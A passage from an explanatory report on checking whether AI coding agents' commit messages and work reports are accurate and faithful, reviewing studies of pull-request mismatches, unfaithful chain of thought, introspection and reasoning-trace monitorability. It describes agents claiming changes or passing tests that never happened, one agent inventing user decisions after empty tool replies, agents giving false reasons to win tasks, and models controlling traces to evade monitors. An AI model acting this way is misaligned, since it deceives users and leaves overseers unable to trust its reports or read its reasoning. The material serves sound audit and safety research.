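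Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They then chose the threshold that best separated the misaligned ones, and classed any pull request scoring below 0.61 as highly inconsistent. Assuming each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a description that fails completely on files but is otherwise perfect scores 0.6, just below the threshold. One that fails completely on only scope or only task scores 0.7, which is above it.

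The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rates differed about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
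| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. Claude Code had only two flagged cases, too few to say much about it. The type of work made a smaller difference, with rates from 1.0% for tests and documentation to 4.0% for chores (routine upkeep).

The researchers sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned pull requests into eight types of inconsistency. The most common, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", where the description claims changes that the agent never made. Descriptions that left out significant changes made up 22.0%, and placeholder or boilerplate text 18.8%. These percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all pull requests. The sample may also overrepresent phantom changes, because the score used to select many of the cases gives most weight to files that the description mentions but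 the diff lacks.

Some of these descriptions probably belong to unfinished work. An agent that describes its plan and then stops leaves a phantom change, one that is described but never made. In GMP terms, this resembles a form signed before the work is done. A reader who mistakes the plan for a summary will be just as wrong whether or not the description was meant to deceive. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

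### Acceptance, and who noticed

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. That is a difference of 51.7 percentage points, or about 65% in relative terms, although Gong and colleagues describe it as "51.7% lower".

Much of the gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the flagged pull requests, more than half, and had only 8 of them accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 83%, which leaves a gap of about 20 points. Gong and colleagues also ran regressions controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, and found that inconsistency was still associated with lower acceptance. They don't claim that bad descriptions cause rejection. Careless work could easily produce both a bad description and bad code.

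Merged pull requests that had been flagged took 55.8 hours on average, against 16.0 for the others. This figure is less reliable because the breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 merged cases, averages about 34 hours. A few very slow merges therefore seem to account for much of the difference. Codex was the only individual agent with a statistically significant delay.

The 115 merges may matter more than the delay to someone deciding whether to rely on descriptions. Maintainers accepted more than a quarter of the pull requests that the score flagged, and those descriptions are now part of the projects' records. Some of the flags will be false alarms, and some maintainers may have noticed the mismatch and merged anyway because the code was good.

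### How far to trust the 1.7%

On the 600 labelled pull requests, the score had a precision of 0.742 (the share of flagged pull requests that were inconsistent) and a recall of 0.548 (the share of inconsistent pull requests that were flagged). These figures fit a sample with 42 inconsistent pull requests, of which the score caught 23 and missed 19, with 8 false alarms.

A rough correction is to multiply the 406 flagged cases by the precision, which leaves about 301 true ones, and divide by the recall to allow for those missed:

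406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550

That would be 2.4% of the 23,247. However, precision and recall depend on the mix of cases, and the researchers stratified the 600 by agent, task and score to include enough of each. Low-scoring pull requests are therefore much more common in the sample than in the full collection. Nearly all pull requests in the full collection score above the threshold, so even a low rate of misses among them adds up to many cases.

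Another equally rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged cases were misaligned, or 3.3%. At that rate, the 22,841 unflagged pull requests in the full collection would include about 760 misaligned ones, bringing the total to about 1,060, or 4.6%. This is probably too high, since the stratified sample should contain a larger share of borderline scores than the full collection. The researchers would need to reweight their labelled cases to correct for this. They also chose the threshold using labelled data, and warn that this weakens any claim about the absolute rate.

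All these percentages count partially aligned descriptions as aligned and cover only what the agent changed. The score is calculated without an execution log, so "full test suite passes" would get the same score whether the agent had run 12 tests or all 240. It also doesn't test the stated reason for a change, which needs different methods.

### High similarity scores

Two other studies from January 2026 reached more favorable conclusions about largely the same collection of pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They measured how similar each description was to its diff using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. With one model, CodeBERT, the similarity averaged 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is the maximum.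 They concluded that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits.

The score of 0.94 is hard to interpret. Even the least similar of the agents' descriptions scored 0.72, which suggests that CodeBERT gives a high score to almost any description paired with almost any diff. The study doesn't report the average score for descriptions randomly paired with the wrong diffs, which would be a useful comparison. Word overlap between descriptions and diffs was close to zero, but this isn't alarming because people describe code in English.

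Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. "Lowers the duplicate threshold to 0.80" and "raises the duplicate threshold to 0.95" are about the same thing and would probably get similar embeddings, although at most one of them can fit a given diff. Gong and colleagues tried an embedding method on their labelled sample and got an F1 of only 0.150, compared with 0.630 for their own method. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The embedding method caught 33 of the 42 misaligned pull requests, but it flagged nearly 400 of the 600 in the sample. They used a different embedding model, so this is not a direct test of CodeBERT, but it is a good reason not to treat similarity as evidence of accuracy.

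Ogenrwot and Businge also looked only at merged pull requests. Of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged, 291 never got that far.

The second study, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), found that agents described single commits better than people did but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse. For commits, Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a new message from the diff and compared it with the real one. Median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, and agents scored 0.86 while people scored 0.88.

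That last comparison leaves out the diff. If the agent in the invented example had copied "full test suite passes" from its commit message into the pull-request description, the score would have risen because the two texts agreed. Agreement between two accounts by the same author is weak evidence that either is true. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

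### Tests and actions that never took place

Checking claims about tests and other actions requires the execution log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests or a deployment had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise.

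The share of such episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026. But objections of all kinds became rarer per turn over the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that agents misreported more often. The growth was also not statistically significant when editor-based and command-line sessions were analyzed separately. The study can count only the false reports that developers noticed and complained about, so the total is unknown.

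Yang and colleagues avoided that problem by sampling 435 work reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). They call these claims unfaithful, but they judged whether the records support a report, not whether an agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

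The studies that reported rates of 37% and 1.7% used very different thresholds. Gong and colleagues counted descriptions that as a whole fit the diff badly. Yang and colleagues counted a long report if even one claim in it failed, and they could use logs to check claims about tests, deployments and causes. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. The reports Yang and colleagues sampled also came from SWE-chat, as did over a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study, so these results are less independent than they look. Developers who opt into public logging may also differ from those at a company with private code.

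Outright invention was uncommon in the cases Yang and colleagues examined most closely. They classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed, and 21 misreported the outcome of a check. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing something real:

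- An agent kept only one line of a code checker's output, a count of the files checked with the note "No fixes applied", and told the user "All clean". That line can appear even when the checker has found errors, and a later run did find one.
- Another passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the pull request used.
- A third reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after pushing a fix. The health check was genuine, but it concerned the previous version.

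A reviewer who confirmed only that each check ran would have passed all three reports. The log has to show what each check covered and which version it ran on.

Agents do sometimes fabricate records, though. In one session that Transluce describes, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times the agent used it. After each one, the agent recorded a specific choice by the user, and it committed a file of "decisions" for other agents to follow. The user found out only after wondering why nobody had asked them anything. The log showed the empty answers, but an auditor who had only the file would have taken it for a record of the user's wishes.

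A similar problem arises when an agent changes its work after testing it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions in its building and optimisation tasks. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. In four of these, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's admission of failure therefore seems more believable than its claim of success, although finding no contradictions in 21 reports is compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 13%.

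*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepted an agent's "verified" flag only if a relevant check had run after the last change to the code. The flag failed this test in 22 of 510 runs with one set-up and 32 of 510 with another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts call for some caution because a single AI assistant did the reviewing and could see the overall results.

A false claim about a test also differs from a claim that turns out wrong because the test was inadequate. The judging rules in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, count an accurate report of the visible tests as honest even if the code later fails hidden ones. But if an agent reports a check that the log shows it never ran, the rules count this as a knowingly unsupported claim. Under these rules, "12 of 240 tests pass" would have been an honest message even if the other 228 had all failed.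 It is harder to show from a log alone that the agent knew its claim was unsupported, because context compaction may have removed the test count before the agent wrote its report.

### Automated checkers

A company that runs hundreds of agent sessions a day will want software to check the rationales before a person does. Zhang and colleagues tested six openly available language models on whether a commit message matched its diff. To get enough inconsistent messages, they had a model alter good ones in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, turning "add" into "remove", or changing the stated purpose. On average, the models caught 86% of the inconsistent messages but accepted only 64% of the consistent ones.

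At that false-alarm rate, if 24 of every 1,000 messages were inconsistent, in line with the rough 2.4% above, the models would catch about 21 of them and also flag some 350 consistent ones. Only about one alarm in 18 would be right. Real inconsistencies may also be harder to spot than manufactured ones. The models were better at detecting wrong files, components and operations than wrong purposes, and the purpose is the part of a rationale that the diff can least confirm.

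Access to the log helps in checking claims about what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It extracts the claims from a report, compares each with the session's records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it identified false or unsupported claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall. The published rates imply that it caught about 421 of 484 such claims and wrongly flagged about 42 others. The same model, given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, had 78.75% precision and 59.71% recall.

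FaithDetector's recall could be lower on claims that nobody extracted for labelling, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. It can also be too strict. In one case, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a particular file, which the command normally does, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues recommend using it to support a reviewer, who should still verify the evidence it points to. They also warn against carelessly training agents on its verdicts, because an agent may learn to write claims that the detector misses.

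A short program can check some claims without a language model. For example, it can read "12 passed" in the test output, count 240 tests in the project and block a message containing "full test suite". Better still, the software around the agent can insert the counts itself, as it does with the model's name and the session identifier. The agent would then not need to describe the test run, and the reviewer could use the time to check the claim "improves duplicate removal", which test counts cannot confirm.

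## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the change

Suppose the agent in the invented example had written a more careful commit message at 14:06: "Lowered the duplicate threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 to catch near-duplicates. Ran 12 of 240 tests; all passed." The gateway time-stamps the message, and the diff and test output match it. The message could still mislead a reader about why the agent lowered the threshold. The engineer had asked for a shorter training run, and deleting documents shortens the run whether or not they are duplicates.

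The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to let the agent adjust other filters. If the agent was looking for near-duplicates, it should leave a filter alone once few remain, but if it was cutting run time, it may go on deleting useful documents.

A rationale is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the change, even if those reasons are wrong. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) reports that 13.5% of coding agents' claims about existing code were faulty, compared with 14.7% of their predictions about code they had yet to write and 5.5% of their claims about the task. Most of the faulty claims misdescribed the behaviour of real functions and files. If an agent misreads a function, changes the code because of that misreading and gives it as the reason in the commit message, the rationale is faithful but mistaken. Some of the "faulty technical explanations"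 that Yang and colleagues found in work reports may be of this sort. A reason can also be true and well supported without having played any part in the change.

### Changing a suspected cause and running the task again

Rereading a rationale can't settle whether it is faithful, since a faithful explanation and an invented one can have identical wording. The main test is an experiment:

1. Choose something that may have caused the change but that the rationale doesn't mention.
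2. Run the task many times from the same starting point, with the suspected cause present in half of the runs and absent from the rest.
3. Compare how often the agent makes the change in each group.
4. Read the rationales from both groups. If the agent's behaviour depends on the suspected cause but its stated reasons stay the same, the rationales leave out something that produced the change.

The test needs many runs because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can act differently on the same input.

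In the invented example, the company restores its files to their state at 14:00 and runs the agent 40 times on a copy of the project. The agent gets the engineer's original instruction in 20 runs, and in the other 20 it gets a request to review the pipeline's settings that doesn't mention run time.

| Instruction | Runs that lowered the threshold | Messages from those runs that mention run time |
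|---|---|---|
| Shorten the training run | 17 of 20 | 0 |
| Review the pipeline's settings | 2 of 20 | 0 |

If the run-time instruction had no effect and 19 of the 40 runs would have lowered the threshold anyway, the chance that 17 or more of them would be in the first group is about one in 600,000. The instruction clearly affects what the agent does, yet all 19 messages give duplicate removal as the reason.

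This result describes how the agent tends to behave, so an auditor investigating one change, made at 14:02, can only estimate whether the instruction made the difference. Without the instruction, the agent lowers the threshold in about 2 runs out of 20, so roughly 2 of the 17 changes made with it would probably have happened anyway. Assuming the instruction never discourages the change, it made the difference in about 15 of the 17, or 88%. It probably did so at 14:02 too, but the auditor can't be sure.

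The company should also test the reason the agent did give. It could keep the run-time instruction but use training data where the pairs scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 are plainly different documents, such as weather reports for different days. If the agent still lowers the threshold in about 17 of 20 runs and still writes about near-duplicates, the stated reason has no effect on its behaviour. If the rate drops to 5 of 20, both the duplicates and the instruction mattered, and the original message was incomplete but not false.

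The test can only find causes that somebody thought to vary, and weak influences take many runs to detect. If a cause raises the rate of a change from 30% to 50%, the company needs about 93 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The test also requires the model version that made the change, which the provider may have withdrawn. These limits make the test better suited to a type of change that an agent makes often than to every commit.

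*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) shows that researchers can run this kind of experiment on commercial agents. Claude Code and Codex CLI worked on 40 projects where an instruction file called AGENTS.md conflicted with the existing code. By default, the agents mostly followed the file, and only 7.5% of Claude Code's choices and 0.8% of Codex CLI's matched the code. Adding a one-sentence instruction raised these shares to 94.4% and 88.3%. Without that sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. An investigator who saw only the diff might look for a coding error, although it was the instructions that needed fixing.

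### Planted hints

Most research on faithfulness uses exam questions, because a researcher can plant a possible cause in the question and then look for it in the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased their prompts with patterns in where the right answer appeared or with a suggestion from a supposed authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned these features.

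*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning traces were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

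Young repeated the design on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. Another model judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

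How often the model acknowledged a hint in its trace depended heavily on the kind of hint. It acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those saying it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last figure is a concern for long agent sessions, because an agent that resumes work from a compacted summary often reads that it has already decided something.

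These percentages don't transfer well between settings. A different classifier found acknowledgements in 82.6% of the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one, a gap that Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader judging standard and possible updates to the model. Neither number is a sound basis for estimating how often a commit message omits the real reason.

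Young's comparison of traces with final answers is more useful here. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a keyword search doesn't seem to be enough evidence for that, because an answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out the hint just to be brief. A commit message can leave out the deciding consideration for the same reason, so a company that keeps the trace has a better chance of finding it.

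An agent may also have a reason that it isn't supposed to reveal. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represented people in a workplace who had confidential reasons for wanting a particular task. To claim the task, an agent had to give a false or misleading reason, reveal the confidential one or refuse to explain. In one set of 100 agents, 28 made false claims, 38 misdirected their readers and 26 did not deceive them. One agent noted in its trace that calling its user strong for the task "would contradict her self-assessment", then posted that the task was "a real fit". A company whose agents handle confidential plans could reduce the temptation to deceive by letting them write "reason withheld" in a commit message, with the name of someone who can supply it.

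### Contradictory answers without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models' reasoning is faithful on ordinary questions, without artificial hints. It tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The two questions in each pair made the same comparison in opposite directions, so the correct answer was yes to one and no to the other.

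In one test, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often wrongly answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect that the model tended to answer no regardless of the facts.

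The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between its two questions and the difference matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. Rewording a question may simply change which facts the model recalls, and the researchers can't fully rule out this innocent explanation. However, in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and switched arguments.

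The better models did well on factual comparisons. But Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect when several answers are defensible, and choosing a filter threshold is that kind of decision.

A company can adapt the method without guessing a hidden cause. It could ask the agent, in separate sessions, to assess a proposal to lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 and a proposal to raise it from 0.80 to 0.90, using the same data and goal. If the agent recommends both changes and argues well for each, its arguments aren't determining its recommendations, and it may be approving whatever someone proposes.

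### Asking the model why

Asking the agent is the quickest way to get a reason, but the answer is good evidence only if the agent has some access to what produced its behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model's account of how it added two numbers was wrong. When the model adds 36 and 59, one internal path approximates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

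Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so checking the explanation for mathematical errors would find nothing wrong. A commit message can likewise give a sound reason for a change that came about in some other way. Anthropic also found that when the model was given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer, and the written steps still look like an ordinary derivation.

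Tracing a model's computation in this way is not yet a practical audit method. When Anthropic published the work, each trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models can report on their internal states. The researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A report of an injected thought was therefore informative, but a denial was only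 weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

The paper counts a self-report as introspection only if the report is accurate, it would change if the internal state changed, and the model did not infer it from its own output. An agent that rereads its diff and works out a plausible reason fails the third requirement, since any other reader of the diff could do the same.

Follow-up work suggests that models notice a disturbance more easily than they identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was odd but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) again found moderate detection with no false alarms, and linked the ability mostly to the later training that turns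 a model into an assistant. These experiments didn't test reasons for decisions, but the models were weakest at reporting content, and a change rationale has to report the content of a reason.

### How much an omission proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint experiments make traces look worse than they are, because any short explanation of a huge computation has to leave things out and a missing hint may only show that the trace is incomplete. With three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of them in many settings, and for 60% with one model and hint type. Those traces had affected the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

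They also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it does little to help someone relying on a record. If a model mentions the hint in 13.4% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 90%. A company normally keeps one commit message per change, and at that rate about 87% of the messages would omit the cause. The message in the invented example might leave out the run-time instruction because the engineer already knew it. That would clear the agent of deception, but PIC/S wants the record to show what influenced the decision, and a later reader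 doesn't know what the engineer knew.

Researchers can also test a trace by altering it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting a trace short after each sentence and having the model answer from there. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model had probably settled on it by then. The paper cautions that reasoning produced after the conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful, since the model can still describe its grounds correctly.

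*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. The paper calls such reasoning decorative. That may be too harsh, because if two sentences support the same conclusion, removing either one alone changes nothing. Also, one of the two tasks was judging whether a text is positive or negative, which a capable model can do without written reasoning. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their reasoning sentences.

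In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) match the tests to three ways a trace can fail and point out that no single test detects all three. The last column applies their scheme to the invented example.

| Failure | Test | A sign of it in the filter example |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Plant a cue and see whether the trace mentions it | The run-time instruction changes the threshold, but the trace discusses only duplicates |
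| Writing text gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether the result changes as it should | Reversing the argument about duplicates leaves the threshold at 0.80 |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace and see whether performance drops | A paraphrase with the same apparent meaning leads to a different threshold |

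### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The case for relying on traces is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without them. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text, so when a problem takes many steps, a conventional model has to write intermediate results into its trace and use them later. The trace then contains at least part of the working that led to the answer.

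An agent needs hardly any reasoning to change a threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, so it can write almost any explanation without affecting the result. Suppose the engineer had instead asked for a 30% cut in run time while losing as few distinct documents as possible. The agent would have had to try several thresholds, count the deleted documents and compare the estimated run times. Most of this work would appear in both the execution log and the trace. If it does, a reviewer can trust the stated reason for a difficult decision more than the reason for an easy one.

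Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing, or is about to do, by observing it, including by reading its trace. A trace can help with this even if it doesn't fully describe the computation. A single sentence about shortening the run "whether or not they are duplicates" would be enough to alert a reviewer to the filter change. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. Davies and Bearman also cite Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 frontier models and found that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

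Newer models can do more without writing anything down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". According to Davies and Bearman, the card also reports that Astra can do far more tasks without any trace.

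OpenAI notes, however, that the most worrying results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, which it sometimes managed. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor while leaving weaker evidence of why it acts.

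Reports from other developers are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although its traces remain legible. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is slightly more able to control its traces than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still finds unfaithful thinking in its internal tests, but less in more powerful models. The developers use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these disclosures.

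The model's architecture may also matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman describe the design as letting a model do more reasoning outside its trace. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Changing models can therefore weaken the records of a company that keeps traces as evidence, even if its logging stays the same.

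### Training a trace to look good

A trace is useful evidence of a reason if it is more likely to contain that reason when the reason influenced the decision than when it didn't. In a made-up case, an agent writes "checked that the extra deletions are duplicates" in 80% of the runs where such a check led to its decision, and in 10% of the runs where it didn't. If the two kinds of run are equally common, a reader who sees the sentence can be 89% confident that the check mattered. Training can eliminate the difference between these two rates.

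Suppose the developer then rewards traces that contain careful-sounding checks. The sentence now appears in 95% of the first kind of run and 90% of the second, and the reader's confidence drops to 51%. The traces look more thorough, but the sentence is now almost no help in telling the two kinds of run apart.

Penalties can do similar damage. If a developer penalises traces that mention cutting corners, the agent can avoid the penalty by either not cutting corners or not mentioning it. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content creates pressure to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. A drug firm would have the same problem if it disciplined operators for every late entry they disclosed.

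Leaving traces out of the reward avoids that pressure but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Young also cites Chen and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, yet the models mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded answers, so mentioning the hint earned no reward.

Developers can do better by training on cases where they know the cause. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method called verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to mention the cues that influenced them and cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. This also trains the content of the trace, but a researcher who planted the cue can check whether the model is right to mention it. It is less certain whether the habit extends to causes nobody planted. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite an encouraging result in which training a model to be consistent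 under one type of bias helped with eight others. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will optimise for mentioning hints instead of for faithful reasoning, so a company should ask whether a provider tested its model on influences it did not use in training.

### People also construct reasons

People's explanations of their own behaviour can also be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of these shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from general ideas about which causes are plausible, much as Anthropic suggests Claude does when it explains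 how it adds numbers.

Choice-blindness experiments get people to explain choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the reason. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many defended the face they had rejected, sometimes citing details that only that face had, such as earrings.

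Anthropic's introspection paper reports a result loosely similar to that of the swapped-photograph study. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if they also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional, even though it hadn't chosen it.

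These findings make it unfair to reject an agent's reasons merely because they are partly constructed, since an engineer's may be too. But they don't show that the two are equally reliable. The stocking and photograph experiments involved trivial choices between similar things. An engineer who spent a week comparing thresholds probably knows more about why she chose one than the participants knew about their choices. She may also remember a conversation that nobody recorded. However, the company can restore an agent's starting conditions and run it 40 times, which it can't do with her.

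### Whether GMP needs the motive

A drug inspector could reply that GMP requires records of what people did and observed, and a justification that the evidence supports, but has never required insight into anyone's motives. When Huons blamed dirty glassware for a failed test, FDA didn't have to find out whether the laboratory believed it, because the firm's own experiment counted against the explanation.

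The reply is largely right, and it makes the reviewer's job easier. A motive is what led the agent to make the change, while a justification is an argument that the change is acceptable. In the filter example, a reviewer can test the justification by reading a random sample of 200 documents that the filter deletes at 0.80 but would have kept at 0.90. If 190 are true duplicates, the new threshold is probably good for the data, even if the agent only wanted a shorter run. If only 60 are, the justification fails, even if the trace accurately shows why the agent made the change.

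The reviewer should draw that sample herself, because an agent that has already settled on 0.80 can search for favourable evidence and report the best it finds. Suppose it examines 20 small groups of deleted documents and describes the one with the most duplicates. Every number in its rationale could be correct, but the evidence would still make the filter look better than it is. Readers can judge a justification by its evidence only if they know how that evidence was selected, and the selection may depend on the agent's motive.

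Motives also matter more in GMP than the reply suggests. Besides the PIC/S guidance on recording what influenced a decision, FDA asks for root causes after it finds falsified records, and the MHRA Inspectorate suggests looking for the person's incentive. By then the concern has shifted from whether one batch is acceptable to what else the same cause has affected.

The same applies to the agent. Good evidence for the new threshold can justify keeping that change, but it doesn't show whether the agent's next change will be sound. If a request to save time led the agent to delete data, the company needs to review every task with such a request, including those whose commit messages never mention time. If the agent instead misunderstood the similarity score, the company needs to review every task that used the score. The company can't tell from the justification alone which set of tasks to review.

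## What to do when a rationale is missing or was written later

Sometimes there is no rationale to check. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) classified 2,823 commit messages from 675 AI-written pull requests and found that 29.6% left out what had changed, why, or both. Other rationales are written but later lost when commits are squashed or retention settings delete them.

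In one version of the invented example, the company never built a gateway. The agent lowered the duplicate threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 on 1 September 2026, and the engineer typed "Update filter config" as the message for the squashed commit. The company deleted the execution log 30 days later. On 6 October a reviewer notices that the filter deletes more documents than it used to, but she can't find out why. A colleague suggests asking a model to write the missing rationale.

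### What the model has to go on

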